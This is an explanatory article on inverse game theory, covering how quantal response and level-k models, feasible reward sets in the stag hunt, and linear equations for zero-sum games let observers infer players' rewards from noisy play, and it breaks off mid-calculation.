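# Inferring rewards and designing policies in games whose players are only approximately rational

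## Games, rewards and models of imperfect rationality

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Usually, the analyst writes down what every player wants and works out how they will act. In inverse game theory, an observer starts with a record of behaviour, such as bids, manoeuvres in traffic or poachers' raids, and tries to infer the players' aims from it. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) names auctions, pricing and security games as settings where estimates of the players' payoffs help in writing the rules or predicting the effect of changing them.

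Inferring players' rewards and designing policies for them both require an assumption about how well the players choose. People make mistakes, stop thinking early, misjudge risks and learn as they go, so an observer who assumes they choose perfectly will interpret every mistake as a preference.

### Games, policies and equilibrium

A game in matrix form consists of the players, the actions available to each, and a table of every player's reward for every combination of actions. The table below shows a prisoner's dilemma from a 1993 experiment by the economists James Andreoni and John Miller, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) use in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. Each cell lists Row's reward first and Column's second.

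| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 7, 7 | 0, 12 |
| **Row defects** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Row's numbers make up Row's reward function (economists say payoff or utility), and Column's numbers make up Column's. A policy, or strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. This game has only one situation, so Row's policy is a single number, the probability of cooperating.

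Row earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever Column does. It gets 12 instead of 7 if Column cooperates, and 4 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own policy, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to defect. This equilibrium is not a good outcome for the players, because each gets 4 when each could have had 7 if both had cooperated.

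Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. In a lopsided version of matching pennies, which Goeree and colleagues also discuss, two players each show heads or tails. Row earns 10 if both show heads, 2 if both show tails and 1 otherwise, while Column earns 2 when the coins differ and 1 when they match. Either player could exploit a predictable opponent. In the only Nash equilibrium, Row shows heads half the time and Column shows tails 90% of the time. Row then expects 1.9 from either action and has no reason to prefer one.

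A Markov game is played over time. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) uses a definition in which the game has a set of states, such as the positions of two cars. At each step all the players act, and the current state and their actions determine the probabilities of the next state and each player's reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. Each player tries to maximise its expected return, the sum of its rewards over time, discounted so that later rewards count for less.

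### The forward and inverse problems

*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) separates two problems. The forward problem, or policy design, is to work out which policies the players will follow, or which policy one of them should adopt, given the rewards and a model of how players behave. The inverse problem, or reward learning, is to work out which rewards explain the players' observed behaviour, given such a model.

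A single decision-maker who keeps choosing A over B presumably gets more from A. In a game, the choice also depends on what the other players are expected to do. Suppose Column, in the matching-pennies game, shows heads and tails equally often. Row then expects 5.5 from heads and 1.5 from tails. If Column shows tails 95% of the time instead, Row expects 1.45 from heads and 1.95 from tails, so its best action changes even though its rewards are the same. To infer Row's rewards from its choices, an observer therefore has to know what Row took Column's policy to be, and Column's policy in turn depends on Row's. This is why, as Yu and colleagues point out, a theory of several learners has to replace the optimal policy with some notion of equilibrium.

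The same record of play can imply different rewards under different models of behaviour, so *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) treats the choice of model as a central challenge of the field. Even under a single model, several reward functions may fit the observed play. The feasible reward set contains all of them, and Barbara and colleagues aim to estimate the whole set. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind observed would shrink the set to one member, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it.

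### Why perfect maximisation is a poor assumption

Reward learning usually relies on the likelihood of a candidate reward function, which is the probability that the recorded actions would have occurred if that function were the true one. For independent choices, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the separate actions. A perfect maximiser takes a suboptimal action with probability zero, and one zero makes the whole product zero. A single act of cooperation among thousands of defections would therefore rule out the prisoner's dilemma table above, although the table is correct. The observer would then have to find another reward function under which that cooperation was optimal.

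Such slips appear in most data on human play. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten sets of experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave probability zero to an action that at least one person chose. They then added a fixed chance that a player picks an action uniformly at random, but on eight of the ten data sets Nash equilibrium still predicted worse than all five behavioural models they tested.

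One problem with that repair is that it makes a ruinous mistake as likely as a trivial one. People err more often when the consequences are small, and a usable model of noise should reproduce this pattern.

### The logit response

The standard choice is the logit response, also known as the quantal or softmax response. Write *u(a)* for the reward a player expects from action *a*, given the other players' policies. The player chooses *a* with probability

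$$\pi(a)=\frac{\exp(\lambda\,u(a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\lambda\,u(a'))}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions available. The rationality parameter λ sets how sharply choices follow rewards. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the player comes close to perfect maximisation. Many papers use the inverse, 1/λ, under the name of temperature.

Two quite different stories lead to this formula, and Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, set out both. In the first, the player perceives each reward with an error, *u(a)* + *ε(a)*, and picks whichever action looks best. The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail:

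$$\Pr[\varepsilon\le c]=\exp\!\big(-\exp(-\lambda c-\gamma)\big)$$

The constant γ, about 0.577, makes the average error zero, and a larger λ makes the errors smaller. To find how often *a* looks best, convert each perceived reward *x* into a waiting time *s* = exp(−λ*x* − γ), so that the highest perceived reward becomes the shortest wait. Putting this into the Gumbel formula gives

$$\Pr[s(a)>t]=\exp\!\big(-t\,e^{\lambda u(a)}\big)$$

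which is the law of an alarm that goes off at random with rate exp(λ*u(a)*). When several such alarms run side by side, the chance that a given one rings first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. That fraction is the logit formula.

In the second story the player perceives everything correctly and has a taste for randomness. It chooses its whole policy to maximise expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are:

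$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a)\;-\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

A Lagrange multiplier κ enforces the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*a*) to zero gives *u(a)* − (log π(*a*) + 1)/λ + κ = 0. Hence log π(*a*) equals λ*u(a)* plus a constant that is the same for every action, so π(*a*) is proportional to exp(λ*u(a)*). *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) gives the full proof. Researchers call the bonus entropy regularisation. Engineers often build it into learning algorithms, so the formula, which only roughly describes a person, can describe a machine exactly.

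The two stories give identical choice probabilities, so choice frequencies alone cannot distinguish them. But the assumption that errors are independent across actions is explicit in the first and only implicit in the second. That assumption is doubtful when two actions are very similar, such as two almost identical routes to work, since someone who misjudges one will probably misjudge the other. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) uses a nested version of the rule that allows similar actions to be grouped.

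### Reading rewards from choices

Take two actions with expected rewards 1 and 0. At λ = 1 the player picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. At λ = 4 the figure is 98%. To run the calculation backwards, divide the probabilities of two actions and take the logarithm. The sums in the denominators cancel, leaving

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}=\lambda\,\big[u(a)-u(b)\big]$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of *a* against *b*, which an observer can estimate by counting how often the player chooses each. It is 1 for the 73% player and 4 for the 98% player.

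A perfect maximiser who always picks *a* reveals that *a* is at least as good as *b*, but not how much better it is. An observer can infer the size of the gap from how often a noisy player mistakenly picks *b*, so imperfect rationality makes the inverse problem easier, provided the observer has the right model of it.

The equation also has limits that more data cannot remove. Only the difference between rewards enters it, so rewards of 101 and 100 produce the same 73% as rewards of 1 and 0, and the level of the payoffs stays unknown. The difference is also multiplied by λ, so a player who chooses the better action 98% of the time may have λ = 4 and a gap of 1, or λ = 1 and a gap of 4. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which fits λ to the play of language models, notes that multiplying all payoffs by *s* divides the fitted λ by *s*, so the same player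 appears a hundred times less rational when dollars are restated as cents.

With more than two actions, the observer gets one such equation for each action other than a reference action. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) uses these equations to turn reward learning in two-player games into a linear system. But each *u(a)* in a game is an average over the other players' actions, so each equation usually constrains a combination of table entries rather than a single one.

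### Quantal response equilibrium

The logit formula describes how one player responds to given policies of the others. If everyone responds this way, their policies must be consistent with each other. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a set of policies in which every player responds noisily to the others' actual policies. Players make mistakes, but they have correct beliefs about how often others do. The paper proves that such an equilibrium always exists and that, in the logit case, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. In Markov games, the long-run expected return replaces the one-step reward in the formula.

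In the prisoner's dilemma above, let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then costs a player 4 + *p* compared with defecting, so a symmetric QRE has to satisfy

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(\lambda(4+p))}$$

At λ = 0.4, the solution is a cooperation rate of about 16%. Andreoni and Miller paired strangers at random in each round and saw cooperation in roughly 10–20% of choices outside the first and last rounds. In a second prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, the same λ gives 22%, and the experimenters observed 20–25%. Goeree and colleagues warn against expecting λ to carry over like this in general, because subjects and payment schemes differ.

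An observer who saw the 16% and knew that λ was 0.4 could recover the reward a player gives up by cooperating, 4.16, but not the four separate rewards that determine it.

Because players in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) hold correct beliefs about each other's play, the model makes stronger predictions than a Nash equilibrium with added noise. In the Nash equilibrium of the matching-pennies game, Row shows heads half the time, however large the prize for matching on heads. Experimental subjects in Row's position choose heads more often. In the QRE at λ = 1, Row shows heads 89% of the time, and Column, who anticipates this but exploits it imperfectly, shows tails 69% of the time.

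One player's errors can also make another's more likely. Goeree and colleagues describe a pricing experiment in which two firms each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper firm sold one unit; the more expensive firm had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Undercutting a rival is always profitable, so the Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction. But when the fraction was 0.8, the average price was 121. If one firm sometimes sets high prices erratically, the other loses less by pricing high too, and the QRE average, with a λ estimated earlier from a different game, was 128. When the fraction was 0.2, the QRE average was 78 and the subjects averaged just under 70. Both predictions were somewhat high, but respectable for a model with nothing fitted to the experiment.

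Researchers dispute how much a good fit proves. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that QRE can reproduce any behaviour in any matrix game if the analyst can choose the error distributions freely. Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applications assume independent, identically distributed errors, which rules out a lot of behaviour, such as cooperation rates of 50% or more in the prisoner's dilemma. They concede that this assumption doesn't restrict behaviour much in a single game. In reward learning, the rewards an observer recovers are therefore only as good as the assumption about errors, and a close fit to play in one game does little to test that assumption.

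A game can also have more than one QRE. Games in which players gain by coordinating often have several when λ is high, and the analyst then needs a rule for choosing among them. Two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, have a unique QRE when both players use the logit response, and Virk and colleagues work with this unique QRE.

### Level-k reasoning and other departures

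QRE allows for noisy choices but assumes that players have correct beliefs about how others will play, which is a strong assumption for people who have never played a game before. In level-k models, players reason only to a limited depth and may be wrong about everyone else. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, often choosing at random. A level-1 player responds to opponents it assumes are level 0, a level-2 player responds to opponents it assumes are level 1, and so on up to a small number of steps. In the original versions, players above level 0 choose a best response, apart from occasional errors. In quantal level-k, the variant that Tian and colleagues use, they give logit responses instead.

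In the matching-pennies game, an observer who misjudges a player's level can infer the wrong rewards. A level-1 Row expects a random opponent and shows heads. A level-2 Column expects heads from Row and shows tails. A level-3 Row expects tails from Column and shows tails too. The level-1 and level-3 Rows have the same rewards but make opposite choices. An observer who mistook the level-3 Row for level 1 would conclude that tails gives Row a higher expected reward against a random opponent, when in fact heads does.

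The two approaches are more closely related than they look. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, studies players who all give logit responses but differ in λ. In one version the players know how λ varies across the population, and in the other they systematically underestimate how sharply others respond to payoffs. Which approach describes players better probably depends on their experience. In the pricing experiment's more competitive treatment, the first-round average of 88 was close to the level-k predictions, and prices then fell as the subjects learned.

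An observer can also assume that players perceive risk in a distorted way. Tian and colleagues do this with prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and judge outcomes as gains or losses. Or the observer can assume only that players have low regret, meaning that over a long run of play, repeating any single action would not have earned them much more than their actual choices did.

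## What one observed equilibrium of the stag hunt leaves undetermined

Two hunters each choose, without consulting the other, whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version below, a share of the stag is worth 2, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
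|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag or for both to hunt hare. Both do better in the stag equilibrium, but hare is the safer choice. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this game to show how little an observer can learn about the players' rewards from one equilibrium, even when the observer knows that the players are perfectly rational.

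### Two inequalities for eight payoffs

Suppose the observer sees both hunters hunt stag every time. Write *R*₁(*a*, *b*) for Row's reward and *R*₂(*a*, *b*) for Column's when Row does *a* and Column does *b*. Neither hunter gains by switching alone, so

$$R_1(\text{stag},\text{stag})\ge R_1(\text{hare},\text{stag}),\qquad R_2(\text{stag},\text{stag})\ge R_2(\text{stag},\text{hare})$$

The behaviour implies nothing beyond the two inequalities. Four of the eight payoffs, the ones a hunter receives when the other hunts hare, appear in neither. Freihaut and Ramponi give two other payoff tables that satisfy both inequalities, shown here beside the true game with Row's reward first.

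| Outcome | True stag hunt | Stag-dominant game | One-of-each game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Row stag, Column hare | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Row hare, Column stag | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Equilibria without randomising | both stag; both hare | both stag | both stag; one of each |

In the stag-dominant game, a hunter should hunt stag whatever the other does, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. In the one-of-each game, two hare hunters do each other great harm, and the players can settle on one hunting stag while the other hunts hare. Watching the same pair for longer would not show which game they are playing, since hunting stag together is an equilibrium of all three games, and even of a game in which every payoff is zero.

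Reward learning for a single decision-maker also has degenerate solutions, including the zero reward. But a single decision-maker's optimal policies all earn the same reward, while the equilibria of a game can earn very different rewards. It therefore matters which equilibria a wrong reward function adds or removes.

An observer who also saw pairs settle on hare would learn that *R*₁(hare, hare) is at least *R*₁(stag, hare), which rules out both alternatives. Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter feasible set of only the reward functions that support every equilibrium of the original game. They concede that this set is hard to use, because computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general-sum Markov games, where the players' rewards need not add up to zero.

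### Feasible rewards when play continues

In a Markov game, an action also affects which states the players reach later. Suppose the observed equilibrium involves no randomising, and let *b*\* be Column's action in state *s*. A reward function for Row is feasible if, for every state *s* and every action *a*,

$$R_1(s,a,b^*)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b^*)\,V(s')-A(s,a)$$

Here *P* gives the probability of each next state *s'*, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. *V* can be any function of the state. *A*(*s*, *a*) is what Row would lose by taking *a* once in state *s* and then returning to its usual policy. It is zero for the action Row was seen to take and zero or more for every other action.

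When Row adds up its discounted rewards, the −γ*V*(*s'*) from one step cancels, on average, the *V*(*s'*) from the next. This leaves *V* at the starting state minus the accumulated penalties *A*, so Row does best by avoiding the penalties, as it was observed to do. The observer can therefore choose any *V* and any nonnegative penalties.

The observed equilibrium does not restrict Row's rewards when Column plays any other action. Freihaut and Ramponi's explicit lemma applies the formula to every joint action, which would fix those rewards as well and exclude the true stag hunt from its own feasible set. Their implicit condition averages over the actions Column actually plays, so it leaves those rewards unrestricted, as does their stag-hunt example.

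### The Nash gap

To measure the damage a wrong reward function can do, Freihaut and Ramponi use the Nash gap. An algorithm computes policies π̂ that are an equilibrium under the inferred rewards. The gap is the most that any player could gain, under the true rewards, by abandoning its part of π̂:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat\pi)=\max_i\,\max_{\pi_i}\;\big[V_i(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i})-V_i(\hat\pi)\big]$$

*V*ᵢ is player *i*'s true expected return, and π̂₋ᵢ is the other players' policies. The gap is zero exactly when π̂ is an equilibrium of the true game. Suppose the observer infers the one-of-each game and advises Row to hunt stag and Column to hunt hare. In the true game, either player could gain 1 by switching, so the gap is 1.

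In a longer game the loss accumulates. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a Markov game whose first step offers two actions. If the players match, they receive rewards of 2 or 3, and then 1 each at every later step. If they fail to match, they get nothing at that step or any later one. The observer sees them match on the first action. One feasible reward function also makes both ways of mismatching equilibria. With γ = 0.99, players who follow one of those equilibria earn nothing, though either could earn at least 101 by switching actions. This gap is of order 1/(1 − γ), the largest order possible when rewards are bounded. An algorithm that picked at random among the three non-randomised equilibria of the inferred game would have an average gap of at least 67.

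This loss occurs with perfect knowledge of the players' policies and the game's dynamics. Freihaut and Ramponi also ask how much data an observer needs without that knowledge, assuming a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and joint action. For equilibria without randomising, the number of samples that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\prod_i|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

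where *R*max bounds the rewards, |*S*| is the number of states, |*A*ᵢ| is the number of player *i*'s actions and ε is the tolerated gap. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 12,000. The product over players grows exponentially, so that ten players with two actions each already contribute a factor of 1,024.

For any true reward function, enough data guarantees that the estimated set contains some reward function whose equilibria all have a gap below ε. The guarantee doesn't identify which one, so even an observer with perfect knowledge can choose a reward function that leads to a gap of 101.

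Rewards chosen sensibly from the feasible set can still be useful. In a small grid world where two agents walk to their goals, Freihaut and Ramponi compared copying the agents' actions with inferring rewards and computing new policies from them. They chose feasible rewards that made the observed actions better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. With few samples, copying sometimes did better in the original grid. When they added an obstacle, one agent never reached its goal under the copied policy, while the inferred rewards still produced good policies.

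### What noisy play adds

Now let the hunters give logit responses, as they do under entropy regularisation. The penalty *A*(*s*, *a*), which the observer could only bound, becomes a quantity the observer can measure. If μ is Row's policy and ν is Column's, Row's rewards satisfy

$$\sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,R_1(s,a,b)=\frac1\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P^{\nu}(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

with *P*^ν the transition probabilities averaged over Column's policy. (Freihaut and Ramponi write λ for the temperature, which is 1/λ here.) For a stag hunt played once, subtracting the equation for hare from the one for stag removes *V*. Let *x* be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunter goes for stag, and *y* the advantage of hare over stag when the other goes for hare. If Row hunts stag with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, then

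$$q\,x-(1-q)\,y=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The inequality is now an equation, but there is still only one equation per hunter, and each hunter has four unknown payoffs. If the observer knows λ, the equation determines only the average difference in payoff between hunting stag and hunting hare, weighted by the other hunter's observed mix.

In the true stag hunt, both *x* and *y* are 1. In one QRE at λ = 4, each hunter goes for stag 98% of the time, and the equation becomes, to three decimals, 0.979*x* − 0.021*y* = 0.958. The true values satisfy it, but so do *x* = 0.957 and *y* = −1, which make stag better whatever the other hunter does. The observer has learned *x* fairly well and next to nothing about *y*, because the hunters rarely faced a partner who went for hare. The inferred game can therefore still lack the hare equilibrium.

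A spurious equilibrium in which one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare is harder to produce. It would require *x* to be at most 0 and *y* to be at most −45, which is a very large reward for hunting stag alone. This probably explains why, when Freihaut and Ramponi repeated the inference 10,000 times on their small Markov game, the rewards inferred from QRE observations created no new pure-strategy equilibria and correlated better with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash play.

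The improvement fades as players become more rational. Freihaut and Ramponi's sample bound for QRE data has the same form as the one for Nash play, but with an extra factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest probability with which a player takes any action. For the hunters at 98%, that factor is about five million. This is an upper bound, and the observer may need far fewer samples in practice. But the payoff for a rare combination of actions is still hard to learn, because the observer has to divide by a small and poorly estimated probability.

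A second observation, in which the partner mixes differently, would supply a second equation and determine both *x* and *y*. With many states, *V* is also unknown and must be determined. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that two opponents who induce different dynamics but the same average rewards can be enough to determine those averages up to a constant, if a rank condition holds. Individual rewards can be separated from the averages if each reward is the sum of a part that depends on Row's action and a part that depends on Column's. But then the advantage of stag would be the same whatever the partner did, and the game would not be a stag hunt. Recovery is more promising in two-player zero-sum games, which Liao, Zhu and colleagues study in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2025).

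Even if we knew *x* and *y* exactly, we could not tell whether the players would be better off at the other equilibrium. Like the stag hunt, a game that pays both players 1 for matching and 0 otherwise has *x* = *y* = 1, so logit players behave identically in the two games at every λ. Yet both players gain by moving from hare to stag in the stag hunt, while neither gains by switching equilibria in the matching game. Deciding whether it is worth paying to move a group from one equilibrium to the other therefore requires information beyond the players' choices.

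### How many quantal response equilibria there are

Freihaut and Ramponi turn to entropy regularisation largely because, they write, it yields a unique equilibrium. The stag hunt is a counterexample. With *x* = *y* = 1, a QRE in which both hunters choose stag with probability *p* has to satisfy

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\lambda(2p-1))}$$

The value *p* = 0.5 is a solution for every λ. The right-hand side has slope λ/2 there. Up to λ = 2, its curve crosses the 45-degree line only at that point. Above λ = 2, the curve is steeper than the line at *p* = 0.5 and then bends back across it on each side, which gives two more solutions. At λ = 4 the solutions are about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. No solution is asymmetric, because each hunter's probability of hunting stag rises with the other's.

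Freihaut and Ramponi cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) on this point, but that paper proves uniqueness of the QRE only for weighted zero-sum polymatrix games. These are networks of two-player games where the players' payoffs, suitably weighted, add up to zero.

A short calculation also gives sufficient conditions for a unique QRE in general-sum games with two players and two actions each. Let *k* = *x* + *y* measure how much the other player's choice changes the advantage of stag, with *k*₁ for Row and *k*₂ for Column. The slope of a player's logit response is at most λ|*k*|/4. A QRE is a fixed point of the map that applies one player's response and then the other's.

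- If *k*₁ and *k*₂ have opposite signs, one player wants to match and the other to differ, as in matching pennies. The round trip is then a decreasing function, which crosses the diagonal exactly once, so the QRE is unique at every λ.
- If they have the same sign, the QRE is unique whenever λ²*k*₁*k*₂ is below 16. In the stag hunt *k*₁ = *k*₂ = 2, which gives λ < 2.

The second condition is not necessary. A prisoner's dilemma can violate it and still have one QRE, because defection is better whatever the other player does. Games other than coordination games can also have several equilibria. In Chicken, each player wants to choose differently from the other, and *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) plots the critical points of the game's QREs as each player's rationality varies. For larger games, *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Rationalizability* (2021) states that the conditions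 for uniqueness are not yet fully studied.

In long games, several QREs can exist at lower λ because future rewards raise the stakes of the present choice. In Freihaut and Ramponi's Markov game with γ = 0.99, *k* is 203 for both players at the first step, and several QREs exist once λ exceeds about 0.02.

The equations for the rewards still hold at every QRE, but forecasts can be wrong. An observer could watch hunters who choose stag 98% of the time, recover the right payoffs, solve for the equilibrium and arrive at 2%. The Nash gap would not reveal the error, even in the version adapted to entropy regularisation, because 2% is also an equilibrium of the true game. Several equilibria can even help the observer if different groups settle on different ones. The groups at 98% and 2% together give two equations, whose only solution is *x* = *y* = 1.

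### Estimating the whole set

If the data are consistent with many reward functions, an observer can report all of them. For two players with known policies this is computationally easy, since linear inequalities define the feasible set. With many players the payoff table is too large to handle, because thirty players with two actions each have over a billion joint actions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, therefore study games whose payoffs depend on a small number of parameters, such as congestion games on a road network. They show how to find, in polynomial time, payoffs consistent with a given correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. If the observer must also infer the structure of the game, such as which players affect which, the problem is in general NP-hard. Freihaut and Ramponi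 conclude from these results that we should not expect a polynomial-time method for inverting Nash equilibria either, without further assumptions.

The observer also has to estimate the policies from a finite record, and Barbara and colleagues work out how much data this takes in two-player matrix games. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any payoff table in either the true or the estimated set to the nearest table in the other. For exact Nash play, accurate estimation can be impossible. Suppose Column always hunts stag. If Row does too, the feasible tables are those in which *R*₁(stag, stag) is at least *R*₁(hare, stag). If Row hunts hare once in a million rounds and this is still an exact equilibrium, Row must be indifferent, so the two rewards must be equal. An observer with a record of a few thousand rounds can almost never tell these cases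 apart. Yet with payoffs between −1 and 1, a table with *R*₁(stag, stag) = 1 and *R*₁(hare, stag) = −1 belongs to the first set and lies at a distance of 1 from the second.

Barbara and colleagues get round this in two ways. One is to assume that players take every action they use at all with at least some minimum probability. The other is to require only an α-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than α by switching. In that case, with *n* actions per player, a tolerated error ε and a permitted failure probability δ, the necessary number of observations is of order

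$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,\alpha}$$

A simple procedure achieves this rate when ε is small. It counts how often each player takes each action and returns every payoff table for which those frequencies form an α-equilibrium. A cruder analysis would put α² in the denominator. The bound improves because players in an α-equilibrium can only rarely take actions that are much worse than their best one, and the sampling error in the total frequency of rare actions is small.

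This approach assumes much less than the logit model about how people err, so the observer learns less from it. For the same hunters at 98%, with α = 0.03, the observer can conclude that stag's average advantage over hare is between about −0.03 and 1.4, whereas the logit equation would put it at 0.96. More data would make the estimates of the interval's endpoints more precise but would not make the endpoints converge.

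### Choosing a central point

Some uses require a single reward function. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inverse Game Theory*, propose the incenter, the point of the feasible set furthest from its boundary. They assume that each player's reward is a known set of features weighted by unknown parameters, and collect all the parameters in a vector θ. Every deviation a player could have made but didn't gives an inequality ⟨θ, *v*⟩ ≤ 0, where the vector *v* describes the deviation. Multiplying θ by a positive number changes none of these inequalities, so the feasible set is a cone and only the direction of θ matters. The incenter is the direction that makes the largest angle with the nearest face of the cone. To find it, one minimises the length of θ subject to

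$$\langle\theta,v\rangle+\lVert v\rVert\le 0\quad\text{for every deviation } v$$

which is a convex problem. Small errors in the data tilt the faces of the cone slightly, and the incenter is the choice that tolerates the most tilting before it becomes inconsistent with the observations.

With continuous actions, such as prices, there are infinitely many deviations, so Cui and colleagues replace the constraints with a loss that penalises the worst violation for each observation. The loss also works when players are only roughly in equilibrium, in which case there may be no θ that satisfies every inequality. In tests on price competition, traffic networks and aggregative games, where each player cares only about a summary of what the others do, the method outperformed earlier ones. It also scales better than an earlier approach that needed more than 120,000 constraints for four players and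 500 observations.

A reward estimate that is robust to errors in the data can still be far from the truth about payoffs the data don't constrain. When both hunters always choose stag, the incenter gives Row 1 for hunting stag together, −1 for hunting hare while Column hunts stag, and 0 for either choice when Column hunts hare. Both hunting hare remains an equilibrium, but only because Row is indifferent between stag and hare when Column hunts hare. If the observer adds the correct assumption that a hare is worth the same to Row whatever Column does, the incenter instead assigns −1 to hare in both cases and 0 to hunting stag alone. Stag is then Row's better choice whatever Column does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium.

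## Recovering the payoffs of zero-sum games from noisy play

In the stag hunt, each hunter has its own payoff table, and the game can have several QREs. A two-player zero-sum game is easier because it has only one payoff table and one QRE. Column loses whatever Row wins, so both players' choices are evidence about the same payoffs. Liao and colleagues use this to turn reward learning into a system of linear equations, and they work out when the system has exactly one solution.

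### From equilibrium to linear equations

Let *Q*(*a*, *b*) be the amount Column pays Row when Row takes action *a* and Column takes action *b*. Row has *m* actions and policy μ, and Column has *n* actions and policy ν. In the entropy-regularised game, the players solve

$$\max_\mu\,\min_\nu\;\sum_{a,b}\mu(a)\,Q(a,b)\,\nu(b)+\frac1\lambda H(\mu)-\frac1\lambda H(\nu)$$

where *H* is entropy. Column is minimising, so the minus sign in front of its entropy makes that term a bonus for randomness too.

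The solution is the QRE, which Liao and colleagues note is unique. To see why, suppose there were two equilibria, (μ, ν) and (μ′, ν′). Equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so μ and μ′ would both be best responses to ν. But the entropy bonus leaves Row only one best response to each of Column's policies, so μ and μ′ must be the same. The same argument for Column shows that ν and ν′ are the same.

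At the QRE, both players give logit responses, so the log-odds of each action against action 1 satisfy

$$\sum_b\big[Q(a,b)-Q(1,b)\big]\nu(b)=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)},\qquad a=2,\dots,m$$

$$\sum_a\big[Q(a,b)-Q(a,1)\big]\mu(a)=-\frac1\lambda\log\frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)},\qquad b=2,\dots,n$$

An observer who knows λ and both policies has *m* + *n* − 2 linear equations in the *mn* entries of *Q*. If each player has ten actions, that is 18 equations for 100 unknowns.

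Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the payoffs depend on a few known features. Each pair of actions has a vector φ(*a*, *b*) of *d* features, and the payoff is a weighted sum of these features, *Q*(*a*, *b*) = ⟨φ(*a*, *b*), θ⟩. For penalty kicks, the features might be whether the goalkeeper dives to the side of the shot and whether the kicker shoots to the stronger side. The observer then has to find only the *d* weights in θ. Substituting the features into the equations gives a system *X*θ = *y*, in which *X* has *m* + *n* − 2 rows and *d* columns and *y* contains the log-odds divided by λ.

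If θ is a solution, then θ + *v* fits the play equally well exactly when *Xv* = 0, so the solution is unique if and only if *X* has rank *d*. This requires at least as many equations as weights, but that isn't sufficient. The entries of *X* depend on the observed policies as well as on the features, so the same features can determine the weights in one game but not in another.

### Two weights from two probabilities

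Suppose each player has two actions, and Row wins θ₁ if both choose their first action, θ₂ if both choose their second and nothing otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that Row chooses its first action and *q* the probability that Column does. The equations become

$$q\,\theta_1-(1-q)\,\theta_2=\frac1\lambda\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p\,\theta_1-(1-p)\,\theta_2=-\frac1\lambda\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With θ = (2, 1) and λ = 1, the QRE is *p* ≈ 0.522 and *q* ≈ 0.362. An observer who knows only these two probabilities and λ can work backwards. The log-odds are 0.088 for Row and −0.567 for Column, so

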